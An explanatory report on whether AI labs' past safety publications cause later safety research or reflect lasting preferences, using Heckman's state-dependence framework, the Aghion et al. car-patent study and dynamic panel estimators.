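# Does past safety research shape future safety research at AI labs? Estimating path dependence in research direction

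## What would it mean for past safety research to shape future safety research?

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train and study advanced AI models. Some of their work is safety research, which aims to make AI systems less dangerous or easier to control. Much of the rest is capability research, which aims to make the systems more capable. A lab's research direction is how it divides its work between the two.

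A lab that published many safety papers last year will probably publish many this year. Economists call this persistence, whatever its cause. One possible cause is feedback, where last year's papers made this year's easier to write or more attractive to attempt. Another is a lasting preference for safety research, in which case the lab would have done just as much this year without last year's papers.

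Past safety research can shape a lab's future research without fully determining it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses a language model to judge from titles whether 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index concern safety. Safety's share of output falls over time at Anthropic and rises at OpenAI. Titles are a rough measure, and the fall may mean only that Anthropic's product teams have started to post more. But if the trends are real, a lab's research direction can change within a few years, and it makes sense to ask what causes the change.

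Economists have studied the same question in other industries. The best-known study, *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016), found that car firms with more past patents in clean technology later filed more clean-technology patents. Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for AI labs.

### Heckman's distinction

The standard treatment of this problem is the economist James Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981). It starts from the observation that people who have experienced an event, such as unemployment, are more likely than others to experience it again. The experience itself may have changed their preferences, prices or constraints. Heckman calls this "true state dependence", and it is what feedback means here. Or people may differ in some unmeasured trait that makes the event more likely,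 and the past event only shows who has the trait. Heckman calls this "spurious state dependence". A firm's lasting preference is a trait of this kind.

Heckman uses urns to illustrate the difference between lasting preference and feedback. Each person has an urn of red and black balls and draws one ball per period, and a red ball means that the event happens. If all the urns are alike and everyone puts the ball back, a person's past draws don't help predict the next one. With pure lasting preference, everyone still puts the ball back, but the urns differ. Someone who has drawn many reds probably has a redder urn, so past reds predict future reds even though no draw changes an urn. With feedback, everyone starts with identical urns, but extra red balls are added to a person's urn whenever that person draws red, so an early red drawn by chance makes later reds more likely.

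In another version, someone swaps a random handful of balls in each urn after every draw, regardless of which colour came out. Past draws still help to predict the next few, but older draws help less. A lab could easily work like this. A new chief executive or a frightening incident might make safety a priority for two or three years, and the lab would produce a run of safety papers in which the earlier ones did not lead to the later ones. In *Persistence of Innovation* (2005), a study of German firms, Peters lists such lingering shocks as a source of persistence separate from both feedback and fixed traits.

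Statisticians had met this problem decades before Heckman in the study of accident-prone people. Heckman credits Bates and Neyman with showing in 1951 that accident counts from a single period cannot separate the effect of past accidents from differences between people. That takes panel data, which follow the same individuals over several periods. Heckman studied the employment of married women. For women past their childbearing years, earlier work raised the chance of later work even after allowing very generally for unmeasured differences between them. For younger women the effect was weak. Methods that handled those differences badly "dramatically" overstated the effect of past work.

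### How feedback could run inside a lab

Economists have standard explanations for why some firms keep innovating, and most of them apply to AI labs with some adjustment.

Past safety research can most obviously shape later research through skills and tools. A lab that has built software for inspecting a model's internal workings, or tests for deceptive behaviour, can reuse them. People also get better at safety research by doing it, and Peters notes that firms can learn from unsuccessful projects as well. Less obviously, a firm that already knows a field makes better use of what outsiders discover in it. For example, a lab with experienced safety researchers will probably get more out of a university's new safety paper than a lab with none.

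This lowers the cost of the next project. A team running its first study with a new method has to write the code, get the data and spend weeks on false starts. For the second study, it mainly has to do the work specific to the new question. Part of the first study's cost is also sunk, meaning that a firm cannot recover it by stopping. Peters points out that sunk costs deter firms that have never done research from starting, and discourage active firms from quitting because they would have to pay those costs again to restart.

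The clearest sunk cost is the team a lab has already hired. Holl, Peters and Rammer (2020), in *Local Knowledge Spillovers and Innovation Persistence of Firms*, stress that research requires specialist staff whom a firm cannot use in its other functions. This argument seems weaker for AI labs than for the German firms in their data. Someone who can run large experiments on a language model can often work on either safety or capabilities, and a manager can reassign them quickly.

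Staff can also leave. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Google had just lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic, and that four co-founders had left the start-up Thinking Machines within a year. When researchers leave, they take much of what they learned with them, and the feedback may then occur at a rival.

The remaining channel is reputation, since a lab known for safety work may attract people who want to do more of it. Fortune (2024) suggested that worries about OpenAI's safety standards were helping Anthropic to recruit, citing Jan Leike, who resigned as one of OpenAI's lead safety researchers and joined Anthropic to continue the same line of research. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic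 as to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1.

Those ratios cover engineers in general, and people also move for pay or better colleagues, so the ratios can't be read simply as a reward for a good safety record. Reputation can also lag behind the work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* traces Anthropic's reputation for safety mostly to its output around 2023. If that is right, old papers were still attracting recruits after the lab's research mix had changed, as one would expect if past research affects later research through reputation.

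One mechanism on the economists' list is that firms spend the profits from successful products on further innovation. This applies poorly to safety research because safety papers seldom earn money directly. A good paper might win its team more computing power or more trust from management, but managers decide that, so it depends on the lab's preferences.

### Where a lasting preference could come from

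Founders who start a lab because they fear what AI might do will tend to fund safety research in good years and bad, while those who want to build products quickly will tend not to. Investors also matter, because they choose which founders to back and can later press for revenue. Peters mentions managers' abilities and attitudes to risk as traits that influence innovation but that researchers seldom observe. Both could matter in an AI lab, and neither appears in a publication record.

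The business model is a little easier to see from outside. A company that sells a chatbot to the public has commercial reasons to make it follow instructions and avoid embarrassing answers, so it will do some kinds of safety research whatever its founders believe. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers and found that companies concentrate on work done before a model's release, such as alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) and testing, which is roughly what a seller would want.

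Delaney (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches, then considered what incentive companies have to pursue each one, regardless of how much they had published on it. The three labs had no papers on two further approaches that academics and civil society groups were exploring. The lack of papers on an approach is as hard to interpret as a large number of them. The labs may have had no reason to pursue these two approaches, or they may not have pursued them because they had no earlier work to build on.

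In practice, the two explanations are hard to separate. Founders who care about safety hire a safety team in the first year, and the team then builds tools, trains newcomers and acquires a reputation. The founders' preference explains why the team exists, and feedback is whatever the team's past work adds beyond what the founders would have funded anyway. Under Heckman's definition, there is feedback if two labs, identical except that only one did early safety work, later behave differently. No such pair of labs exists, so the effect has to be estimated statistically.

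### Path dependence

Path dependence occurs when history changes later direction through feedback. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track. The most common gauge in the world, four feet eight and a half inches, comes from the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Engineers have mostly favoured broader track, but the builders of each new railway wanted to connect it with the existing ones, so the old gauge spread.

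In the railway case, feedback ran between firms. Similar feedback could occur among AI labs if one lab's published safety methods make safety research easier at another, which economists call a spillover. Aghion and colleagues found path dependence among car makers both within and between firms.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes processes in which history affects the next outcome from processes in which it affects the long run. A lab's safety output next year could depend on its output this year, while its output in twenty years depends only on its business model. So even if a lab's past safety research feeds back into its later research, an early lead might be permanent or might wear off over a decade. (Page uses "state dependence" in a different sense from Heckman.)

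### The knowledge stock and two invented labs

To test for any of this, researchers need a number for "past work". The usual choice is the knowledge stock, a running total in which older output counts for less each year:

K(t) = output(t) + (1 − d) × K(t−1)

Here K(t) is the stock at the end of year t, and d is the share of the old stock that loses its value each year. Aghion and colleagues set d at 20 percent for car patents, a common assumption in the field, and found similar results with other plausible values. With d at 20 percent, a new lab that publishes 10 safety papers a year has a stock of 10 after its first year. It has 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 after the second and 24.4 after the third. The stock keeps rising by smaller steps toward 50, where the yearly loss of 20 percent equals the 10 papers added.

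Nobody knows the right d for AI safety. Methods that work on one generation of models may fail on the next, in which case the true rate could be well above 20 percent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical model of how much computing power should go to safety, includes a variant that assumes an initial stock of safety knowledge keeps only half of its protective value by the end of a period of rapid AI progress.

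Now suppose lab A always publishes 10 safety papers a year and lab B always publishes 2. Neither is affected by what it did before; their founders just want different things. With d at 20 percent, A's stock settles at 50 and B's at 10.

An economist who knows only these numbers might run a regression, a statistical fit of each lab's yearly output to its stock from the year before. The result is usually summarized as an elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with a one percent change in stock. A has five times B's stock and publishes five times as much, so the elasticity is exactly 1, and past work predicts future work perfectly even though it causes none of it.

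But a world of pure feedback can produce the same numbers. Suppose the founders of A and B want the same things, and every lab publishes a fifth of its existing stock each year because that is what its tools and people allow. If A happened to start with a stock of 50 and B with 10, A publishes 10 papers a year forever and B publishes 2, exactly as before.

A grant would tell the two worlds apart. Pay B for 8 extra papers in a single year, and its stock rises from 10 to 18 in both worlds. Under pure feedback B now publishes 3.6 papers a year instead of 2, and since those 3.6 papers exactly replace what its stock loses, it goes on doing so indefinitely. Under lasting preference B publishes 2 papers the next year and every year after. (A feedback elasticity of 1 is an extreme case. Aghion and colleagues found much less than that for clean car patents, and with a weaker effect the extra output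 shrinks over time.)

Heckman's remedy gives each individual, in this case each lab, its own intercept in the regression, which then compares a lab's good years with its own bad years. It fails here because neither lab has good or bad years. Real labs do vary, but the methods that use this variation have their own problems.

Governments face the same choice when they subsidise firms. Kaiser and Kongsted (2004), in *True Versus Spurious State Dependence in Firm Performance*, followed West German manufacturers and found that 98 percent of those that exported in one year exported again in the next. That figure alone does not show whether a short-lived export subsidy would have lasting results. From further analysis, Kaiser and Kongsted concluded that much of the persistence was feedback, and that a successful subsidy would probably have lasting results.

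For someone deciding whether to fund safety research at an AI lab, feedback means that a temporary grant leads to extra safety work even after the money stops. Under lasting preference, the lab gradually returns to its usual research, and the funder gets only the papers the grant paid for.

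## What did the study of car makers find?

Aghion and colleagues call car makers' research on internal combustion engines "dirty" and their research on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles "clean". They asked whether a carbon tax would move firms from dirty to clean research, and whether a long history with engines would hold firms back. They used the price of fuel, including tax, as a stand-in for a carbon tax.

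Car makers' clean research is an imperfect but useful parallel to safety research at AI labs. Both benefit many people who never pay the firm for them, and both compete for staff and money with work the firm already does well.

### Why a firm with clean cars might want cleaner ones

Aghion and colleagues start with a small economic model in which consumers buy a car together with the energy to run it. Before production, each firm can pay for research that makes its cars cheaper to build or run.

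If a firm already has better electric cars than its rivals, its cars cost less and it sells more of them. Any further improvement pays off on every car it sells, so the firm has more reason than its rivals to keep improving electric cars. But its cars are already cheap, so the next improvement takes less off the price.

A simplified version of the argument shows when each effect is stronger. Let A be the number of cars a firm can build from a given amount of labour and materials, so that doubling A halves the price. Let e be the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. The firm's profit is then proportional to A^(e−1), and one more unit of A adds profit proportional to (e−1) × A^(e−2). If e is 2, this extra profit is the same at every level of A. If e is 3, it grows in proportion to A, so the firm that is ahead gains most from further research. If e is 1.5, it shrinks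 as A grows, so the firm that is ahead gains least.

A high e means buyers readily switch to whatever is cheaper. So the model predicts path dependence only if buyers see clean and dirty cars as close enough substitutes.

This mechanism works through sales, so it probably matters less for AI safety research. But the study's statistical estimates don't depend on the theory, and they would also capture any effect through skills, tools or reputation.

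### Counting and sorting the patents

The patents come from a worldwide database maintained by the European Patent Office (EPO). Most patents are worth very little, and some patent offices are laxer than others, so Aghion and colleagues counted only "triadic" patents. These are inventions with patents granted or applied for at all three of the main offices, in Europe, Japan and the United States. Few people pay for that unless they think the invention is valuable. Each invention counts once, even if it has several patents at the same office.

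The triadic filter removes most of the data. The database holds about 214,000 clean and 763,000 dirty patent applications, but only 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty triadic patents for 1978 to 2005.

Aghion and colleagues sorted the patents by the technology codes that every patent carries. Clean patents cover technology for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, such as a Yamaha power supply for an electric vehicle. Dirty patents cover the parts of a combustion engine, such as cylinder heads and starters. Engine patents that reduce fuel use, such as one for electronically controlled fuel injection, are called "grey". The main results count grey patents as dirty.

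A similar study of AI labs couldn't use these codes, because no office classifies AI papers as safety or capability research. Much of the work would probably be grey. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both easier to control and more useful.

The statistical analysis follows 3,412 patent holders, mostly companies but also some individual inventors, from 1986 to 2005. That gives 68,240 observations, one for each holder in each year. Most are zeros, since the average holder filed 0.08 clean and 0.23 dirty patents a year. A few large firms filed many of the patents, with the top ten holders accounting for 36 percent of the clean ones and 47 percent of the dirty ones.

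### A fuel price for each firm

Fuel prices move with the world price of oil, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other worldwide changes. In 2002, the economist David Popp found that energy prices and past knowledge both influenced energy patents in the United States. But he used national totals, so a shock to the whole economy could have moved prices and patents together.

Aghion and colleagues got around this by calculating a separate fuel price for each firm. Countries tax fuel at very different rates and change those rates at different times, and firms differ in where they sell. General Motors depends more on American drivers than Toyota does, so an American tax rise should matter more to its engineers.

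Sales figures by country don't exist for most small firms, so Aghion and colleagues estimated where each firm sold from where it had patented between 1965 and 1985. Firms tend to seek patent protection where they expect to sell. A firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany would get a fuel price weighted two-thirds to the American price and one-third to the German price, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. For some of the largest car makers, patent shares generally matched sales well. The weights use no patents after 1985, so a firm's inventions during the study period couldn't have changed them.

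### The equation

Each firm's yearly count of clean patents follows this equation:

PAT(i,t) = exp[ a × ln FP(i,t−1) + b × ln KC(i,t−1) + c × ln KD(i,t−1) + f × ln SC(i,t−1) + g × ln SD(i,t−1) + w × X(i,t) + T(t) ] × h(i) + u(i,t)

- PAT(i,t) is the number of clean patents that firm i applies for in year t.
- FP is the firm's own fuel price.
- KC and KD are the firm's knowledge stocks of clean and dirty patents.
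- SC and SD are spillovers, meaning the clean and dirty stocks of other firms. Firms count for more if they have inventors in the same countries as firm i.
- X holds other influences, such as income per person and, in some versions, public research subsidies and emission rules.
- T(t) is a term for each year, which absorbs whatever affects all firms alike in that year.
- h(i) is the firm fixed effect, which absorbs whatever is permanently different about firm i.
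- u(i,t) is everything else.

The function exp keeps the predicted number of patents above zero. Since the prices and stocks enter as logarithms, the coefficients a to g are elasticities. All of these variables are last year's values, because research takes time and because this year's patents shouldn't be used to explain themselves. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the equation has separate terms for firms that lack a clean stock, a dirty stock or both. Dirty patents have an equation of the same form with its own coefficients.

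If the equation were adapted to AI labs, with safety papers in place of clean patents, b would be of most interest.

### The estimates

The table gives the percentage change in a firm's yearly patents that goes with a one percent increase in each item.

| One percent more | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Own clean stock | +0.31 | 0.00 |
| Own dirty stock | +0.14 | +0.56 |
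| Other firms' clean stock | +0.27 | −0.09 |
| Other firms' dirty stock | −0.17 | +0.15 |

Fuel prices have a large effect in the expected direction. A 10 percent rise is associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones.

A firm's own past clean work has a smaller effect. A firm that doubles its clean stock files about 24 percent more clean patents a year, because 2 to the power 0.31 is 1.24. The standard error of the exponent is 0.026, so chance alone is unlikely to have produced this result. If the invented lab B responded to its one-time grant as these firms did, it would publish about 2.4 papers the next year. It would publish 2 if only lasting preference mattered and 3.6 if only feedback did.

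Firms with more past dirty patents also file more new clean ones, which the theory didn't predict. Aghion and colleagues suggest that engine knowledge may carry over to clean vehicles. A firm with a 10 percent larger stock of dirty patents files about 1.4 percent more clean patents but 5.6 percent more dirty ones, so its mix still shifts toward dirty. A firm with a 10 percent larger clean stock files 3 percent more clean patents and no more dirty ones. These differences are the basis for the claim that a firm's history affects the direction of its research as well as the amount.

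Other firms' clean work matters almost as much as a car maker's own. If that carried over to AI, much of the lasting benefit of one lab's safety work would appear in its competitors' output.

When grey patents are separated from purely dirty ones, a larger grey stock goes with more clean patents (an elasticity of 0.19, though only weakly significant), while a larger purely dirty stock doesn't. Knowledge of fuel-saving engines seems to be closer to clean technology than other engine knowledge is. But the stocks move together, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

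Public research subsidies for clean transport had no detectable effect on clean patents. They were associated with more grey patents, probably because governments spend most of the money on fuel efficiency. The study's evidence that outside pressure can redirect research therefore may not apply to grants. That evidence comes from changes in fuel prices, which alter what firms can sell for as long as the changes last.

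Aghion and colleagues also dropped hybrids from the clean group, weighted patents by how often later patents cite them, and left out firms that rarely patent. The broad pattern held. These checks test whether the result depends on the measure of innovation or the choice of firms, but they provide little evidence on whether past patents cause new ones.

### What is causal and what isn't

The case for a causal effect of fuel prices on research is good. Germany didn't raise its fuel tax in response to one supplier starting work on batteries. The results for electricity prices support this too. Higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents, which makes sense because most clean cars need electricity. If growing public concern about the climate were the real cause, one would expect higher fuel prices and higher electricity prices to go with the same kind of research.

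Aghion and colleagues used no such outside source of variation, called an instrument, for the knowledge stocks. An instrument would be an event that changed a firm's stock of clean patents and affected its later research only through that change. Without one, the path-dependence result depends on the firm fixed effects and an assumption about u, the unexplained part of the equation.

If Toyota always favors clean research more than Ford does, the fixed effect h(i) should absorb this permanent difference. The year terms control for changes that affect every firm. Neither controls for changes that affect one firm for a few years, so the estimates also rely on the assumption that u is unrelated to the stocks. This means an unexplained burst of clean patents in one year must not tend to continue into the next.

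This assumption fails in Heckman's urn with the randomly swapped balls. If a firm's board approves a three-year electric car project, the clean stock is larger after the first year, and the firm files more clean patents than usual in the second and third. The regression counts those patents as an effect of the stock, although the board's decision caused both, so the estimate of feedback is too high.

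Old fuel prices may not be a valid instrument for a firm's stock of clean patents. A price rise in 1990 should have left firms with more clean patents in 1995, but it may also have started projects that were still producing patents in 1995. The price rise would then affect later patents directly, not only through the stock.

The spillover estimates have a similar weakness. Two firms with inventors in Japan share a government, universities and a labour market, and any of these could raise clean patenting at both without either learning from the other.

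The estimated effect of a firm's own clean stock also depends heavily on the method used to remove lasting differences between firms. It is 0.31 in the main results, but two other estimators in the paper give 0.43 and 0.88. I therefore think 0.31 is plausible but less certain than its small standard error suggests.

### Newer data with much larger numbers

Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, studied the same industry with data from 2000 to 2016. They sorted patents the same way, used the same 20 percent decay rate and followed 3,646 patent holders. They focused mainly on government limits on how much fuel new cars may use or how much carbon dioxide they may emit, but their equation also includes each firm's knowledge stocks.

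The elasticities on those stocks are far higher than in the earlier study. One percent more clean stock goes with 1.03 percent more clean patents, and one percent more dirty stock goes with 1.09 percent more dirty patents. If this relationship came entirely from past patenting causing new patenting, a firm's lead in clean technology would never fade.

Feedback almost certainly explains only part of the link between a firm's past and later clean patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh controlled for a firm's lasting traits using its average number of patents per year before 2000, in any technology, rather than a true fixed effect. That average reflects how much a firm tends to patent, but not whether it prefers clean technology to dirty. It also treats 1,722 of the 3,646 patent holders alike, because they had no patents before 2000. For example, a company founded in 2001 to make fuel cells will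 file clean patents every year because that is its business, but in the equation this preference can only show up as an effect of its past clean patents. Aghion and colleagues also got much higher elasticities when they controlled for firm differences using patents from before the sample, and suspected that this method failed to remove all the lasting differences.

A smaller part of the gap arises because Rozendaal and Vollebergh took the logarithm of one plus the stock, since many stocks are zero. For a firm with a stock of 1, their coefficient of 1.03 implies an elasticity of about 0.5 with respect to the stock itself. For a firm with a stock of 20, it implies 0.98. The choice of logarithm therefore helps explain the result for small firms but not for the large ones that file most of the patents.

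Rozendaal and Vollebergh set out to study the standards, and the stocks were only control variables. They measured how strict a standard was by how fast the average car maker had to improve to meet it. In 2009, for example, the European Union set a mandatory target of 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for 2015. New cars averaged 145.7 grams at the time, so the industry had to cut about 2.6 grams a year.

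Stricter standards were associated with more clean patents, especially for electric and hydrogen vehicles. Rozendaal and Vollebergh attribute about one-eighth of the clean patents from 2001 to 2016 to the standards. They call this a lower bound because it excludes any further patents that the extra knowledge led to.

The study found no sign that standards reduced dirty patenting. The estimated effect was positive, though mostly too small to distinguish from zero. Firms could meet the targets of the time with better combustion engines, so a stricter target gave them a reason to work on those engines as well. Similarly, a rule or grant might increase an AI lab's safety research, and so shift its research direction toward safety, without reducing its capability research.

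### The simulations

Aghion and colleagues used their estimates to project when the world's clean knowledge stock would overtake its dirty one. Starting from each firm's 2005 stocks, they predicted its patents for the next year, added those to the stocks and repeated the process until 2030. They assumed that income per person would grow by 1.5 percent a year and kept the year terms at their 2005 values.

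With fuel prices at their 2005 level, the clean stock overtakes the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 10 percent price rise narrows the gap, but clean still doesn't overtake dirty until after 2030. Prices must rise 40 percent for the two stocks to be level in 2020. If the higher price also slows economic growth by a quarter of a percentage point a year, they become level in 2022 instead.

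Aghion and colleagues then froze every firm's stocks and spillovers at their 2005 levels, so that new patents no longer made later patents more likely. Clean and dirty innovation both slowed. At constant prices, the gap between them was smaller than before, because dirty firms no longer gained from their growing lead. But the 40 percent price rise also had much less effect. Aghion and colleagues call path dependence a "double-edged sword" because it favours the dominant technology if governments do nothing, but amplifies the effect of policies they adopt.

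The simulated price rise is permanent, however, so firms have a new incentive every year up to 2030. Once a one-year grant to an AI lab ended, it could affect later research only through the extra knowledge it had produced.

### What car makers did after 2005

Clean patents caught up with dirty ones much sooner than the simulations suggest. In Rozendaal and Vollebergh's data, the yearly number of clean patents passed the number of dirty ones in 2009 and stayed higher through 2016. Aghion and colleagues circulated a first version of their paper in 2012, after this crossover, but they had complete triadic data only up to 2005.

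The simulations compare stocks of patents, which change more slowly than yearly counts. If the yearly counts of clean and dirty patents had been equal from 2009 on, decay of 20 percent a year would have reduced the gap between the stocks to about a sixth of its 2008 size by 2016. Clean patents were ahead every year, so the stocks were probably close to equal by then. That is far earlier than in the simulation with constant prices, and perhaps earlier than in the one with a 40 percent price rise.

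*Patents and the energy transition* (2021), a joint report by the EPO and the International Energy Agency (IEA), shows a similar pattern with a broader measure, which counts inventions with patent applications in at least two countries or at a regional office. The figures below are from that report.

| Period | Electric vehicles | Other low-carbon road technology |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 3,166 | 7,277 |
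| 2005–2009 | 6,863 | 10,927 |
| 2010–2014 | 16,871 | 14,432 |
| 2015–2019 | 20,502 | 16,053 |

Electric vehicle patents overtook grey patents, which are mainly for more efficient engines, in 2011. By 2019 the yearly counts were 4,579 and 3,000. The comparison leaves out purely dirty patents, so it doesn't show that clean patents overtook dirty ones.

The trend seems to have continued, with some slowing. The EPO says electric mobility contributed to growth in transport inventions in 2024, while more traditional areas levelled out or declined. Appleyard Lees, a patent law firm, reports in *Automotive* that combustion-engine filings have fallen sharply since 2005, but also that electric-vehicle filings have recently plateaued.

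The early crossing doesn't really refute the estimates. Aghion and colleagues presented the simulations as a rough exploration. The constant-price version didn't match what happened, because fuel prices moved after 2005 and governments brought in binding standards. Batteries for electric vehicles also became almost 90 percent cheaper after 2010, according to the EPO and IEA. A change like that affects every firm, so the year terms would capture it, but the simulations held those terms fixed. The crossing could therefore come early even if the true effect of a firm's own clean stock is 0.31.

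The equation may also have the wrong form, because it assumes that a 10 percent price rise has the same percentage effect on a firm with almost no clean knowledge as on a firm with a great deal. Nesta, Verdolini and Vona (2025), in *Environmental Policy Choice and the Direction of Innovation*, tested this kind of assumption on renewable and fossil-fuel energy patents from 33 countries between 1990 and 2012, and found that a model with thresholds fitted better. In countries with very little expertise in renewables, only direct regulation, such as emission limits, changed the direction of research. Taxes and other price-based policies worked only where expertise was already high enough. This evidence is about energy research at the country level, but if car makers behave similarly, their response to fuel prices would have grown as they learned about clean technology, and the switch would have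 come faster than a constant elasticity implies.

Most of the firms that made the switch were old engine makers. The ten companies that contributed most to low-carbon road technology between 2000 and 2019 were all established car makers or their suppliers, with Toyota far in front. From 2015 to 2019, seven of the ten filed more patents on electric vehicles than on better engines and other conventional improvements, with Nissan and Honda filing about twice as many. A ranking by total patents over twenty years favours old firms over new ones, but decades of work on engines didn't stop these companies from changing direction within about ten years.

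## Which statistical methods separate feedback from lasting preferences?

The car study's estimates for a firm's own clean stock range from 0.31 to 0.88, depending on how the method removes the firm's lasting preference. A simple equation, in which last year's output stands in for the knowledge stock, helps to explain why:

y(i,t) = r × y(i,t−1) + p(i) + u(i,t)

Here y(i,t) is the output of firm i in year t, such as its number of safety papers, and r is the strength of feedback. If r is 0.5, ten extra papers this year lead to five extra next year. The firm's lasting preference is p(i), which nobody observes, and u(i,t) is the year's luck, such as a project that finished early. The task is to estimate r without knowing p(i).

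### Pooled regression

The crudest method ignores p and fits one line through all firms and years. A firm with a high p published a lot last year and publishes a lot this year, so the estimated effect of last year's papers includes the effect of the preference and is too high.

If every firm's output has settled around its usual level, a pooled regression on a large sample gives

r + (1 − r) × s

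where s is the share of all the variation in output that comes from permanent differences between firms. If r is 0.5 and s is one half, the estimate is 0.75. If there is no feedback at all and s is one half, the estimate is 0.5, and all of it is spurious. For the invented labs A and B, whose output never varied, s is 1 and the estimate is 1 whatever the truth.

Controlling for characteristics such as firm size and finances reduces s, but not to zero as long as managers' abilities and attitudes go unmeasured. Peters notes that most earlier studies of innovation persistence didn't account for such differences because their data didn't allow it.

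### Firm fixed effects

A firm fixed effect subtracts each firm's average from its yearly figures. This removes p, which is the same every year, but it also creates a new problem.

Suppose a lab usually publishes 10 papers a year but by luck publishes 18 in year 4. The lucky year raises the lab's average, so year 3, with its usual 10 papers, falls below it. Measured against that average, the data show a poor year followed by an excellent one. This happens around every lucky year, which makes high output seem to lead to low output and hides some of the real feedback.

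Economists knew from simulations that fixed effects fail in this way. Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, worked out exact expressions for the error. For a moderately long panel it is roughly

−(1 + r) / (T − 1)

where T is the number of year-to-year steps in the data. With r = 0.5 and T = 8, this is −1.5/7, or −0.21, so the regression would give about 0.29 when the truth is 0.5. The lecture notes *Topics in Panel Data Econometrics* (2015) give the full formula, which puts the error at −0.205, so the shortcut is good enough here. With 20 steps the error shrinks to about −0.08. With 8 steps and no feedback at all, the full formula gives −0.125, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that publishing safety papers discourages a lab from publishing more.

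Adding firms to a panel of fixed length doesn't reduce the bias, however many are added, and only makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

Some researchers leave last year's output out of the equation and instead regress output several years ahead on another variable today, a method called local projection. *Nickell Bias in Panel Local Projection* (2023) shows that the bias still arises whenever luck in one year can affect the explanatory variable in later years, as it would if a lab's good year brought it more funding.

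*xtlp* (2026), which introduces a command for the statistics program Stata, recommends a correction called the split-panel jackknife. The researcher runs the regression on the whole panel, then on each half of the years separately. Halving the number of years roughly doubles the bias, so doubling the full-panel estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-panel estimates cancels most of it. In the example above, the full panel gives 0.295 and each half gives about 0.09. Doubling 0.295 and subtracting 0.09 gives 0.50, the true value. If the true value were 0.8, the same calculation would give about 0.78. In simulations with this correction, the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The correction assumes that firms behave the same way in both halves, which is doubtful in a young industry.

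The condition that fixed effects need is called strict exogeneity. It requires this year's luck to be unrelated to the explanatory variables in every year, including future ones. Last year's output can't meet it, because this year's luck is part of this year's output, and this year's output is next year's explanatory variable. A knowledge stock has the same problem, since it is a running total of past output. Bonhomme (2025), in *Back to Feedback*, gives the similar case of household savings, which depend by simple arithmetic on what the household spent the year before. (Bonhomme uses "feedback" for any effect of past outcomes on later explanatory variables, which is broader than its meaning here.)

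Bonhomme argues that applied economists assume strict exogeneity far too readily, and that a weaker condition, sequential exogeneity, is often more believable. Sequential exogeneity requires this year's random shock to be unrelated to current and past explanatory variables, but allows it to affect later ones.

### Earlier years as instruments

Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond proposed a method in 1991 that needs only the weaker condition. It works with the change in output from one year to the next:

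y(i,t) − y(i,t−1) = r × [y(i,t−1) − y(i,t−2)] + u(i,t) − u(i,t−1)

The preference p is the same in both years, so it drops out. An ordinary regression would still be biased, because the luck of year t−1 appears both in the error on the far right and in y(i,t−1). Arellano and Bond therefore use output from two or more years back as an instrument for the change in brackets. That output came before the luck of either year. If luck in one year is unrelated to luck in another, the older output can be related to this year's change only through the change in brackets.

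Older output helps to predict changes because firms that did unusually well tend to fall back. When r is close to 1, they hardly fall back at all, so older output is a nearly useless instrument and the estimates are both erratic and too low.

In 1998, Richard Blundell and Stephen Bond proposed a remedy that adds the original equation in levels, with past changes in output as instruments for past output. This works only if a firm's past changes are unrelated to its lasting preference, which is reasonable for firms that have settled at their usual output. If firms with a strong preference are still growing toward a high level, the assumption fails and their growth inflates the estimate of feedback.

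In *Estimating Dynamic Panel Models*, Hausman and Pinkovskiy (2017) tested both methods on artificial data with 1,000 firms and five periods, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. In one version, the firms had already settled around their long-run levels, while in the other they started away from those levels. For example, when r was 0.5, they started at about half their long-run average. The table shows the average estimates.

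| True r | Arellano-Bond, settled firms | Blundell-Bond, settled firms | Arellano-Bond, unsettled firms | Blundell-Bond, unsettled firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.09 |

Arellano-Bond fails badly for settled firms with very strong feedback. Blundell-Bond fails at any feedback strength for unsettled firms, which include any young company still building up its research teams, so it looks like the riskier choice for AI labs. A feedback estimate above 1 would mean that a one-time push leads to ever more output, which is absurd for most firms.

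A researcher can check an Arellano-Bond estimate against two simpler methods, pooled regression and fixed effects. Pooled regression should give an estimate that is too high and fixed effects one that is too low, so a believable estimate should lie between them. If the Arellano-Bond estimate is near or below the fixed-effects one, the instruments are probably weak.

Hausman and Pinkovskiy also offer a method that needs no instruments for last year's output. They write the fixed-effects bias as a function of r and solve for the r that would produce the observed estimate. The equation has as many solutions as there are periods, and some are not real numbers, so they pick the solution closest to a rougher estimate from another method. When the true r was 0.5, the average estimate was 0.500 for both settled and unsettled firms.

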